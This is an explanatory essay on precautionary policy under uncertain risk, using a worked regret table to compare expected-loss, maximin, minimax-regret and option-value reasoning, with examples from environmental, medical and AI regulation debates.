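# Precautionary action under uncertain risk and the asymmetry of regret

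## The choice between acting early and waiting

Precautionary action means acting against a possible harm before the evidence settles whether the harm is real. Governments face this choice over chemicals, epidemics, climate change and new technologies. They can raise a false alarm by paying for protection against a harm that was never going to happen, or miss a warning by holding back and suffering a loss they could have reduced. According to a common argument, a missed warning brings far more regret than a false alarm, so authorities should act before they are sure. Whether that follows depends on a few quantities, most of which fit into a four-cell table.

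The question now arises for artificial intelligence because developers are releasing more capable and more autonomous systems while experts still disagree about how likely the worst harms are. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), two groups of advisers to the European Commission called for stronger testing of deployments that are high-risk or difficult to reverse. By contrast, in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the engineer prof serious (2026) warns against rules for speculative harms and wants regulators to watch closely and react quickly to evidence.

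### Two mistakes in one table

Suppose a measure has a cost of c = 10, in the same unit as the harm. If the risk is real, an authority that does nothing loses L = 200. The measure has an effectiveness of e = 0.25, meaning that it prevents a quarter of that loss. An authority that acts early bears the cost of 10 whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, it also loses the remaining 150, for a total of 160.

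| | The risk is real | The risk is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | loss 160 (regret 0) | loss 10 (regret 10) |
| Wait | loss 200 (regret 40) | loss 0 (regret 0) |

Regret here is the gap between the result of the option chosen and the result of the option that would have been best, given whether the risk turned out to be real. If the risk is real, the best option is to act. Waiting costs L and acting costs c + (1 − e)L, so the regret of having waited is eL − c, or 50 − 10 = 40. If the risk is not real, the best option is to wait, and the regret of having acted is the wasted cost, c = 10. The regret asymmetry is the claim that the regret of having waited exceeds the regret of having acted, as it does in the table by four to one.

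That ratio does not yet tell anyone to act, because it leaves out how likely the risk is. Call the probability p. The expected loss from acting is c + p(1 − e)L and the expected loss from waiting is pL. The two are equal when

p = c/(eL) = 10/50 = 0.2.

Acting early has the lower expected loss when the probability of harm is above the break-even value, here 0.2. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 55 from acting and 60 from waiting; at p = 0.1, it is 25 from acting and 20 from waiting. The break-even probability equals the regret of a needless measure divided by the sum of the two regrets, 10/(10 + 40). The regrets here are four to one; if they were equal, the break-even probability would be one half. The regret asymmetry means only that this probability is below one half, so someone who accepts the asymmetry can still consistently refuse to act on a one-in-ten risk.

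An authority that uses the threshold only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.2. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method developed at the research organisation RAND that similarly starts by asking what one would have to believe to prefer one option to another. RAND analysts applied it when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. The analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money over most of the plausible range of those two quantities,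 a finding that did not require agreement on a forecast.

The table is deliberately simple. It assumes that the authority decides only once and that, if it waits, it has no late fallback, meaning a measure it could still use after the evidence has confirmed the risk. Such a fallback would reduce the loss from waiting. The table also counts cost and loss together, although in practice different people often bear them.

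### Why a large loss is not enough

A measure that hardly works can be a mistake even against a real and terrible harm. Advocates of early action usually point to the size of L, but the formula multiplies L by e. At an effectiveness of 0.04, the measure prevents a loss of 8 at a cost of 10. If the risk is real, acting leads to a total loss of 202, compared with 200 for waiting, so acting is worse whether or not the risk is real. The formula gives a break-even probability of 1.25, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

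| Effectiveness | Regret of waiting if the risk is real | Regret of acting if it is not | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 (acting has a regret of 2) | 10 | none |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 190 | 10 | 0.05 |

With this cost and this loss, the regret asymmetry appears only when effectiveness exceeds 0.10. Below that level, it reverses. A less effective measure can offset a larger loss. For example, a loss of 2,000 and an effectiveness of 0.025 give the same regrets as the original table, 40 and 10, and the same threshold. Much of the dispute over very large harms should therefore be about whether anyone knows what would work, and the size of the harm can distract from that question.

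The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, which illustrates this problem. An authority can add iron acetate to the lake or do nothing. One scientific opinion is that the iron will save the lake, another is that the lake will recover by itself, and a third is that it will die either way. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the iron's side effects on animals that drink there at −5. Doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the first opinion is right, and adding iron has a regret of 5 if either of the others is. Under the third opinion, adding iron is the choice to regret even though the lake dies. The same arithmetic as before gives a threshold of 5/12, or about 0.42, but it applies to the probability that the lake is in danger *and* the iron will save it. An expert who is sure that the lake is dying might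 still put that probability well below 0.42.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and regret

The word "risk" has two uses. In policy it usually means a possible harm, as in "the risk is real". Lempert and colleagues note that analysts often measure it by multiplying predicted probability by predicted consequence, so a one-in-five chance of losing 200 is a risk of 40. Decision theorists use the word for a state of knowledge in which one knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with uncertainty, where the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or vague, and with ignorance, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. The table's headings use the policy sense.

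Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model of the system or the relevant probabilities. This disrupts the calculation more than a vague p does, because the parties may also dispute L and e, which changes the threshold itself. Two experts who both give the risk a probability of 0.3 can reach opposite conclusions if one puts effectiveness at 0.25 and the other at 0.10. In climate economics, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 model structures from the published literature, with no consensus on which is right, and calculated the regret of each candidate policy under each structure. Emitting too much was the worse mistake, largely because climate damage permanently slows economic growth in some of the models. This calculated asymmetry depends on which models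 they included.

Felt regret, the emotion people report after a bad outcome, need not match the calculated gap. An authority that acts early against a real risk has a regret of 0 in the table because it could have done no better, but it has still paid 10 and lost another 150, and its officials may feel wretched. Similarly, a ratio of 40 to 10 does not mean that people would feel four times as bad about waiting, and it would take experiments to find out how they would feel.

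### No-regret, low-regret and robust policies

A no-regret measure has enough benefits unrelated to the risk to cover its cost even if the risk proves unreal. (In machine learning, "no-regret" instead describes an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero over many rounds.) The economists Chisholm and Clarke argued in 1993 for "dual purpose" policies, such as steps against climate change that also improve the local environment. In the table, side benefits are subtracted from the cost. If they are worth 10, the net cost and the break-even probability are both zero. If they are worth 8, the net cost is 2, the two regrets become 48 and 2, and the break-even probability drops to 0.04. That would be a low-regret measure, because acting loses only a little if the risk is unreal.

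The label "no-regret" deserves some suspicion. A measure that pays for itself can be justified without reference to the risk, so it is reasonable to ask why nobody has adopted it already. It is also free of regret only in comparison with doing nothing, since the same money might have bought something better.

A robust policy performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. For example, a third option for the table is a cheaper measure that costs 3 and prevents a fifth of the loss. Its total loss is 163 if the risk is real and 3 if it is not. It is not the best option in either column, but it is never more than 3 away from the best. It also has the lowest expected loss at any probability between 0.075 and 0.7, so people who disagree widely about p could still agree on it. Much of the disagreement over whether to act or wait comes from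 leaving out options of this kind.

### Wrong decisions and bad outcomes

Regret depends on the outcome, so a correct decision can still lead to regret. Suppose the best available estimate of the risk is 0.05. Waiting is correct because its expected loss is 10, against 17.5 for acting early. If the harm then occurs, the authority has a regret of 40 and will probably face an inquiry, but its decision was right given what it knew. An authority that waits when the probability is 0.5 has decided wrongly, even if no harm occurs and its regret is zero.

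A record full of false alarms does not by itself show that the authorities were too cautious. Suppose an authority faces four separate risks, each with a probability of 0.25, and one proves real. If it acts on all four, it spends 40 on precautions and loses 150 to the real one, for a total of 190. If it waits every time, it loses 200. Acting is the better policy here, even though three of the four alarms were false.

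It can be hard to tell a wrong decision from an unlucky one, because what was known at the time includes how reliable the estimates were. In the 1980s, experts advising on the Sumatran rhino compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. Captive breeding had the highest expected value given the experts' own probabilities, and policy makers adopted it, with disastrous consequences. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, finds the outcome unsurprising, because small captive populations are especially vulnerable to demographic accidents and underestimating that one probability could change the ranking of the options. The experts chose correctly given their figures, but they seem to have erred earlier, by relying on a figure they had reason to doubt.

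### Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

In environmental law and politics, the case for early action is called the precautionary principle. It owes much to past episodes, such as asbestos and lung disease, in which regulators waited for proof of cause that came too late for many of the victims. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty definitions of the principle, ranging from weak to strong, and not all of them are compatible.

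The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that when the environment faces a threat of serious or permanent harm, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. An authority that insisted on full certainty would be using a break-even probability of 1, which in the table is correct only for a measure that prevents no more loss than it costs. States that accept Principle 15 give up that threshold, but the text does not set another. Because it covers only "cost-effective" measures, both c and e remain in the calculation.

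The strong form comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. According to *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), published by SEHN, the network that convened the meeting, the participants agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, precautionary measures should follow even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Their rule has no test of cost-effectiveness so, read literally, it recommends action on a threat whatever the measure costs and however little it prevents, including the measure with an effectiveness of 0.04. However, the participants also asked for a review of all the alternatives, "including no action".

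Critics object to both the weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel reports their argument that the weak form is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and that the strong form is incoherent, because regulations also carry risks and the principle would therefore forbid the steps it recommends. The first objection seems overstated, since demands for proof did delay action on asbestos. The second is harder to answer. One common reply is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, but Steel points out that the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also meet that minimum. He thinks the solution is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the scale of the risk, but concedes that its defenders have stated it too vaguely to settle the matter.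 The break-even formula is one way to make it precise when a probability is available.

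## Decision rules that do without probabilities

An authority cannot use the break-even formula if it cannot say whether the probability of harm is above or below 0.2. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases that use only the losses in each possible state of the world, here whether or not the risk is real. The best known are maximin and minimax regret. In the running example, where the measure costs 10 and prevents 50 of a loss of 200, both rules favour acting early, but for different reasons. Each has a weakness that matters for precaution.

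Some choices are easy even without probabilities. The measure with an effectiveness of 0.04 is worse than waiting in both states, so waiting dominates it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance. Choosing among the remaining options is hard because, for any two of them, each is better in some state.

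### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The authority's worst possible loss is 160 if it acts early and 200 if it waits, so maximin favours acting early. The statistician Abraham Wald, who made the rule central to his decision theory in 1950, thought it reasonable when the states have no probability distribution or the decision maker does not know it.

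Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans proposed it in 1948, and the statistician Leonard Savage did so in 1951. The largest regret is 10 for acting and 40 for waiting, so this rule also favours acting. Manski and two colleagues have used it to compare climate policies when climate models disagree.

| | Act early | Wait | Choice |
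|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss (maximin) | 160 | 200 | act |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 10 | 40 | act |
| Expected loss at p = 0.1 | 25 | 20 | wait |

The two rules can give different answers when the measure is less effective. In the example, maximin favours acting whenever the measure prevents more loss than it costs (eL > c), while minimax regret favours acting only when it prevents more than twice its cost (eL − c > c). At an effectiveness of 0.08, the measure prevents a loss of 16 for a cost of 10. Maximin still favours acting, because the worst-case loss is 194 with the measure and 200 without it. But the regret of having waited is now 6 and the regret of having acted is still 10, so minimax regret favours waiting.

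The condition eL > 2c means that the break-even probability, c/(eL), is below 0.5. Minimax regret therefore leads to the choice an authority would make if it put the probability of harm at one half. This holds for any choice between two options in two states, because at equal probabilities the option with the smaller regret also has the lower expected loss. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) contains a closely related result: when a planner has to give everyone the same treatment, minimax regret favours the new one if a certain fraction is at least one half. In the running example, that fraction is 1 − c/(eL). Maximin leads to the choice an authority would make if it were certain of the harm, because both options have their worst outcomes in the column where the risk is real.

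A rule that seems to avoid probabilities can thus lead to the same choice as assuming a rather high one. This is a problem for an authority that knows something about the risk but cannot put an exact figure on it. Suppose its experts agree only that p is between 0.01 and 0.1. Waiting has the lower expected loss at every value in that range, yet both rules favour acting because they ignore the range. The rules are better suited to cases where the experts cannot say which side of the threshold p is on.

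### How maximin treats costs and evidence

Maximin can favour an expensive measure that barely improves the worst outcome. If the measure cost 49 instead of 10, the loss if the risk were real would be 199 with action and 200 without it. Maximin would therefore favour acting, although the authority would pay 49 in every state to reduce its worst loss by 1. Minimax regret would favour waiting, because the regret of having acted would be 49 if the risk were not real, while the regret of having waited would be only 1 if it were. Expected loss would also favour waiting at any probability of the risk below 0.98.

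In *Economic Policy when Models Disagree*, Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné (2012) describe maximin as an extreme form of aversion to uncertainty. They think it may look overly cautious when one model predicts a very large gain from a slightly different policy. Their alternative also needs no probabilities over the models. Policymakers state what they would pay to escape the current range of forecasts, then look for a policy whose projected outcomes are worth that much. This brings cost back into the decision, but policymakers must agree on a price.

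Savage had a different complaint, which Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. He called Wald's rule "ultra-pessimistic" and said that in some cases it would lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. This happens in the running example if the authority has a free test and acts only when the test gives a warning. Suppose the test misses a real risk with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability f. The average loss is then 160 + 40m if the risk is real and 10f if it is not. Under maximin, only the first figure matters, and it is lowest when m is zero. The authority can achieve that by acting whatever the test shows, so it would ignore any test that sometimes misses a real risk.

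Minimax regret does use the test. Manski points out that regret in each state is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes. Here that is 40m if the risk is real and 10f if it is not. A test with m = 0.1 and f = 0.2 has regrets of 4 and 2, both well below the regret of 10 from acting without it. If the authority can adjust the test's sensitivity, it minimizes its maximum regret by setting 40m equal to 10f, which makes a false alarm in the safe state four times as probable as a missed warning in the dangerous one. The asymmetry of regret then gives a regulator a tolerable rate of false alarms, which seems more useful than a general instruction to act.

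Maximin does not always favour precaution in the everyday sense. In Manski's medical example, doctors know the success rate of an existing treatment and have trial results for a new one. Under maximin, every patient stays on the existing treatment however well the trial went, because the new treatment might still be worse. Minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better observed success rate. Maximin rejects whichever option has the worst possible outcome, and in medicine that can mean withholding a drug that works.

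### Adopting part of a measure

So far the authority has had to choose between the whole measure and nothing, but some measures can be adopted in part. An authority might inspect 80% of factories or vaccinate 80% of a herd. Let z be the share it adopts, and suppose that both the cost and the loss prevented are proportional to z. The total loss is then 200 − 40z if the risk is real and 10z if it is not. The corresponding regrets are 40(1 − z) and 10z.

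Raising z reduces one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

40(1 − z) = 10z, which gives z = 0.8.

In general, z = 1 − c/(eL), or one minus the break-even probability. At z = 0.8, both regrets are 8, compared with a largest regret of 10 for the full measure and 40 for waiting. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, derives the same kind of fraction for a choice between an established treatment and a new one. The share that receives the new treatment is its largest possible gain over the old one, divided by the range of its possible effects relative to the old one. Here the measure could be 40 better than waiting or 10 worse, so the share is 40/50.

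Under maximin, the authority adopts the whole measure, because the worst loss, 200 − 40z, keeps falling until z reaches 1. Minimizing expected loss usually means adopting either all of the measure or none of it. At p = 0.1, the expected loss is 20 + 5z, which is lowest at z = 0, and at p = 0.3 it is 60 − 5z, which is lowest at z = 1. An authority with a firm probability would be content with a share of 0.8 only if that probability were exactly 0.2. Otherwise it would regard adopting 80% of the measure as slightly wasteful, so that share is a hedge for an authority that has no firm probability.

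Manski uses an invented disease, x-pox, to explain the appeal of dividing people between treatments. Everyone in a community catches it, and everyone who goes untreated dies. Only one of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole community survives or nobody does. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. He thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. The case for dividing is stronger if some people fall ill later, because the results from the first patients show which treatment to give the later ones.

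He applies the same idea to a school district considering a summer programme before high school. Students complete 2.7 grades on average without the programme, and at first the average with it could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Under minimax regret, the district gives the programme to (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of students. As results come in and narrow the range, the share for each new group rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. The district never has to declare the programme proven or unproven, and each group's allocation is the best under this rule given what the district knows at the time.

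Dividing a measure requires several things that are often missing:

- **Protection has to grow in step with coverage.** Closing 80% of a country's ports to an infected cargo may prevent much less than 80% of the harm. If 80% of the cost bought only 40% of the protection, the loss in the dangerous state would be 188 and the regret 28, far worse than the regret of 10 from adopting the whole measure.
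- **Running two regimes at once has to be cheap.** Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, finds that the minimax-regret choice is always a fraction when the better policy is unclear, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections. In the running example, dividing lowers the largest regret only from 10 to 8, so an extra administrative cost of more than 2 would cancel the gain.
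- **The harm has to stay with the people whose treatment caused it.** Manski's counterexample is carbon emissions. A government can set different rules for different firms, but every firm's emissions affect the same climate.
- **People have to accept unequal treatment.** Choosing at random who gets protection gives everyone the same chance beforehand but unequal protection afterwards. Societies accept this for tax audits and jury service, but they may not accept it for protection against a fatal hazard.

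An authority can sometimes do better by finding another option than by dividing the one it has. The cheaper measure, which costs 3, has a maximum regret of only 3.

### When an extra option changes the choice

Under minimax regret, adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the other two, even if the rule would reject the third. Suppose the harm would come from a new technology, and someone proposes that the authority subsidise faster deployment. The subsidy leads to a loss of 300 if the risk is real and a gain of 50, counted as a loss of −50, if it is not.

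| | Loss if the risk is real | Loss if it is not | Largest regret without the subsidy | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 160 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Wait | 200 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Subsidise faster deployment | 300 | −50 | not available | 140 |

The subsidy lowers the smallest possible loss in the safe state from 0 to −50, so the regret of having acted rises from 10 to 60 and the regret of having waited rises from 0 to 50. Waiting now has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret switches from acting to waiting, although the losses from both are unchanged and the rule does not select the subsidy. Any gain above 30 in the safe state would have reversed the choice. Maximin still favours acting, because the subsidy's worst case is worse than that of acting.

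The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, writing that an undesirable option "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies" (quoted in Manski, 2008, *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*). Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is one of the axioms, or general requirements, that theorists use to compare decision rules, as Milnor (1951) did in *Games Against Nature*. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and notes that none of the usual rules has them all. An iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for some decision problems.

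Minimax regret has a further problem in this example besides the reversal. With the subsidy available, waiting never has the lowest expected loss, since the subsidy is best below a probability of 0.3 and acting is best above it. At p = 0.5, the expected losses are 85 for acting, 100 for waiting and 125 for the subsidy, so minimax regret also no longer agrees with the choice that minimizes expected loss at a probability of one half.

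Dividing the territory between options removes part of the problem. If the authority could apply the precaution to 70% of its territory and the subsidy to the other 30%, its regret would be 42 in both states, below the 50 from waiting, so it would no longer choose to wait. But the subsidy would still affect how much of the territory gets the precaution, because without it the authority would have applied the precaution to 80% and left 20% alone.

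Manski replies that Chernoff gave no reason for his requirement beyond finding it reasonable, and did not show that breaking it makes anyone worse off. In his view, a decision maker should try to do well in the choice it faces, and need not be consistent with what it would have chosen from a different list. This view has some merit. If the subsidy is available and the technology is safe, an authority that acts early does give up 60, and caring about that loss is not obviously a mistake.

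The axiomatic literature has another reply. Someone who has a probability can avoid this problem by ranking options by expected regret. In each state, every option's regret is measured from the same best result, so the differences between options don't change when that result does. At p = 0.1, the expected regrets of acting and waiting are 9 and 4 without the subsidy and 54 and 49 with it, a gap of 5 both times. Minimax regret lacks this protection because it compares the options' worst regrets, which may occur in different states. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) compares several models of minimax regret and treats failures of independence in a person's behaviour as the sign that the person perceives ambiguity.

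The economist Takashi Hayashi showed in 2008 that concern about regret can also coexist with judgements of probability. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) links his idea of regret aversion to a rule that minimises the average of squared regret. Squaring makes a regret of 40 count sixteen times as much as a regret of 10. In the running example, at p = 0.1, an authority following this rule would adopt 64% of the measure, whereas minimising expected loss would mean adopting none of it. The menu affects this rule too, even though it uses a single probability. If the authority cannot divide the measure, the average squared regrets of acting and waiting are 90 and 160 without the subsidy, and 3,240 and 2,410 with it, so the rule favours acting in the first case and waiting in the second. These results show what using regret commits someone to, but not that an authority ought to weigh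 regret in this way.

Manski's reply is convincing when everyone agrees on the list of options, but in public policy the parties often dispute the list. An opponent of precaution who knows that officials use minimax regret could propose an ambitious subsidy with no hope of adoption, just to make waiting look better. Officials who use the rule therefore need to settle which options are feasible before they calculate regrets, and should check whether removing an option changes the choice.

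### Precaution as a decision rule

Critics often treat the precautionary principle as a decision rule like these. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that its strong form forbids every option. Suppose the rule forbids any option that might end in a loss of 100 or more. Acting might end in a loss of 160 and waiting in a loss of 200, so the authority may do neither. But if the measure is fully effective, acting leads to a loss of at most 10, so the rule permits it. Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest for measures that work poorly or have serious side effects, which include many real precautions but not all.

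Sunstein later defended a limited use of maximin for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that avoiding the worst case does not cost too much. That condition excludes the measure that costs 49 to improve the worst outcome by 1. But it does not define "too much", and an authority that sets the limit by comparing the cost with the chance of catastrophe is using a probability again.

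The philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrows more precise conditions from John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable when decision makers have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and when the options it rejects have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can justify a precaution by inventing a disaster.

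The running example meets only some of these conditions. The authority may well lack a reliable probability, and it may care little about the 10 it would save by waiting if the risk turned out not to be real. But if a loss of 200 is unacceptable, a loss of 160 probably is too, so acting does not guarantee an acceptable outcome. With a fully effective measure, the worst outcome of acting is a loss of 10, and Gardiner's case for maximin is much stronger. The subsidy weakens it again, because the authority would then have to care little about giving up 60. His conditions therefore support precaution against a catastrophe mainly when a measure exists that would prevent most of it.

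Another way to turn precaution into a rule is to compare how likely each option is to end in disaster. Sprenger discusses a result by the philosopher Martin Peterson from 2006 about rules of this kind. One version says that if one option is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the decision maker should prefer the other. A weaker version applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad. Peterson showed that both versions contradict a set of three modest assumptions:

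1. The decision maker can rank all the options consistently.
2. The ranking respects dominance.
3. Moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one never makes an option worse.

The conflict arises because most accounts of rational choice allow a large increase in the chance of a good outcome to make up for a tiny increase in the chance of a fatal one, and the precautionary rules never do. In the running example, suppose that "fatal" means a loss of 200 or more. Waiting then has a probability p of being fatal and acting has none, so the stronger version requires the authority to act even at p = 0.001, when the expected loss is 10.15 from acting and 0.2 from waiting. If "fatal" means a loss of 150 or more, both options are equally likely to be fatal, and the rule gives no reason to act even when p is 0.9. Peterson's result is a good reason to reject rules of this form. It does not directly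 count against maximin, which doesn't use likelihoods, or against Principle 15, which is much less specific.

Steel's answer to these problems is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that calls for a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. The original measure is consistent as long as its cost of 10 is not itself a serious harm. Efficiency might then favour the cheaper measure, which costs 3 and leaves a loss of 160, compared with 150 for the original, before counting the cost of either measure. Whether that is close enough depends on how much protection the authority was aiming for. The original measure has the lower expected loss, counting its cost, only if p is above 0.7. An authority with no estimate of p would have to choose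 its level of protection on other grounds.

Sprenger abandons the search for a single rule. The philosopher Katie Steele suggests that precaution means surveying the options thoroughly and giving weight to fairness within and between generations. Sprenger objects that a thorough survey is good practice in almost any decision, and he doubts that the precautionary principle is mainly about ethical goals. He proposes instead that precaution requires robustness. An authority may allow a hazard if models built in different ways indicate that it is negligible, but one favourable model is not enough.

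Suppose five models estimate the probability of harm at 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. The average is 0.16, below the threshold of 0.2, which favours waiting. Sprenger considers averaging less precautionary than a full robustness analysis, and here it hides the one estimate that favours acting. In his discussion of climate policy, he would call inaction precautionary only if most models supported it. Four of the five estimates here favour waiting, so the authority could wait under a majority standard but not under a unanimity standard. It would still have to decide how much disagreement to accept, and whether the model with the 0.40 estimate is good enough to count.

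## Models of timing, learning and irreversible steps

An authority that waits can usually still act later, and one that acts early can often change course. The "act or wait" choice in the four-cell table is therefore between acting now and acting later, with more knowledge but perhaps less time. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, uses this to distinguish prevention from precaution. Prevention means managing a risk whose probabilities are stable, while a precautionary measure is temporary, and the authority expects to revise it as the science improves.

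### Adding a fallback and a repeal to the table

Suppose an authority that waits has a late fallback, which costs 10, has an effectiveness of 0.20, and is used only if the evidence confirms the risk. If the risk is real, waiting then leads to a loss of 170 (10 for the fallback and 160 in remaining harm) instead of 200. Acting early still leads to a loss of 160, so the regret of having waited falls from 40 to 10. The regret of having acted needlessly is also 10, so the asymmetry disappears and the break-even probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the fallback is only four-fifths as effective as the early measure.

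The early measure may be reversible too. Suppose evidence disproves the risk halfway through the measure's life, and the authority repeals it after spending 5 instead of 10. The regret of needless action is then 5. If the fallback is still available to those who wait, the break-even probability is 5/(5 + 10), or one third.

| | Regret of waiting if the risk is real | Regret of acting if it is not | Break-even probability |
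|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no repeal | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Late fallback only | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Repeal only | 40 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Late fallback and repeal | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |

If d is the extra loss from acting late against a real risk, and s is the cost the authority cannot recover if the risk is unreal, then the break-even probability is s/(s + d), as in the original table. An advocate of early action who describes the harm but not the fallback of acting late therefore omits about half of what the authority needs to know.

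The fallback helps only if the confirmation comes before the harm. If there is a one-half chance of that, the average regret of waiting is 25 rather than 10, and the break-even probability without repeal is 10/35, or 0.29. Repeal is also uncertain, because agencies and firms get used to a rule and may defend it after the reason for it has gone. If the authority repeals a needless measure only half the time, the average wasted cost is 7.5, and the break-even probability with a dependable fallback is 0.43 instead of 0.33.

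An authority can also pay to learn sooner. Suppose monitoring costs 2 and raises the chance of timely confirmation from one half to one. If the early measure cannot be repealed, monitoring and then deciding has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is between about 0.13 and 0.40. Below that range, waiting without monitoring has the lowest expected loss, and above it, adopting the full measure does. Monitoring is itself an early measure, so a policy of waiting for evidence can require spending money now.

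### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a step is irreversible and more information is coming. Claude Henry showed the same thing independently that year. They had in mind projects such as developing wild land, which cannot be undone. Preserving the land leaves open the choice to develop it later, and option value is the value of keeping that choice open until more is known.

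Treich gives a two-period example. A project, such as a dam or a new technology, costs 500 and brings a benefit of 200 in the first period. In the second period it brings either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and the discount rate is 10%. Investing at once has an expected value of

−500 + 200 + (0.5 × 1,000)/1.1 ≈ 155.

The standard rule says to invest, because the figure is positive. But the investor could instead wait until the second period, see which case holds, and pay the 500 only in the good one. That plan is worth

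0.5 × (1,000 − 500)/1.1 ≈ 227.

Waiting is better by about 73, even though it gives up the first-period benefit of 200. If that benefit were 300, investing at once would be worth about 255 and would be the better choice. A large enough loss from delay outweighs the option value of waiting.

The gain comes entirely from learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value of holding back as

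E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, and E is the average over what might turn out to be true. The expression on the left is the average result for someone who chooses after hearing the news. The one on the right is the result for someone who must settle on one choice before hearing it. The difference can't be negative, since a person who has heard the news can always ignore it. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk. In Treich's example, an investor who had to decide blind about the second period would expect to gain 500 and pay 500, so waiting without learning is worth nothing.

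The literature has two definitions of option value. In this example, Fisher's formula gives 227, the whole value of learning for someone who waits. The definition that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in investment theory gives 73, the amount by which waiting beats investing at once. Fisher argued that the two were formally equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they are different quantities and call for different decision rules. An analyst using Fisher's formula should compare 227 with the project's value of 155, and postpone because 227 is larger. The 73 already accounts for the project's value, so an analyst using that figure should postpone because it is positive. It would be a mistake to subtract 73 from 155 and go ahead because 82 is left.

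Few studies estimate how large option value is for real environmental decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes work by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica. However, this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation they required for giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more exceeded 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvements. That sample is small. Option value here counts against the environmental measure, because committing money to the clean-up would mean giving up the chance to wait.

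### When the prospect of learning favours caution

These examples are all-or-nothing choices, but a government usually decides how much of a pollutant to allow. For choices of degree, the prospect of learning can favor either more or less of the activity now. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition for determining which it favors. Let x be the scale of the activity in the first period, and let π be the probabilities people will assign to the possible states after the news arrives. J(x, π) is the best expected result they can then achieve. Its slope in x, written Jₓ, is how much one more unit of the activity in the first period changes that result.

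Better information moves people's later beliefs further from their present ones, in either direction, without changing the average belief. If Jₓ is concave in π (its graph bends downwards), this spread lowers its average value, so an extra unit of the activity today looks worse and the prospect of learning leads to less of it. If Jₓ is convex, the prospect of learning leads to more. Less of the activity means more flexibility in some problems, such as emitting a pollutant that nobody can remove, but not in all.

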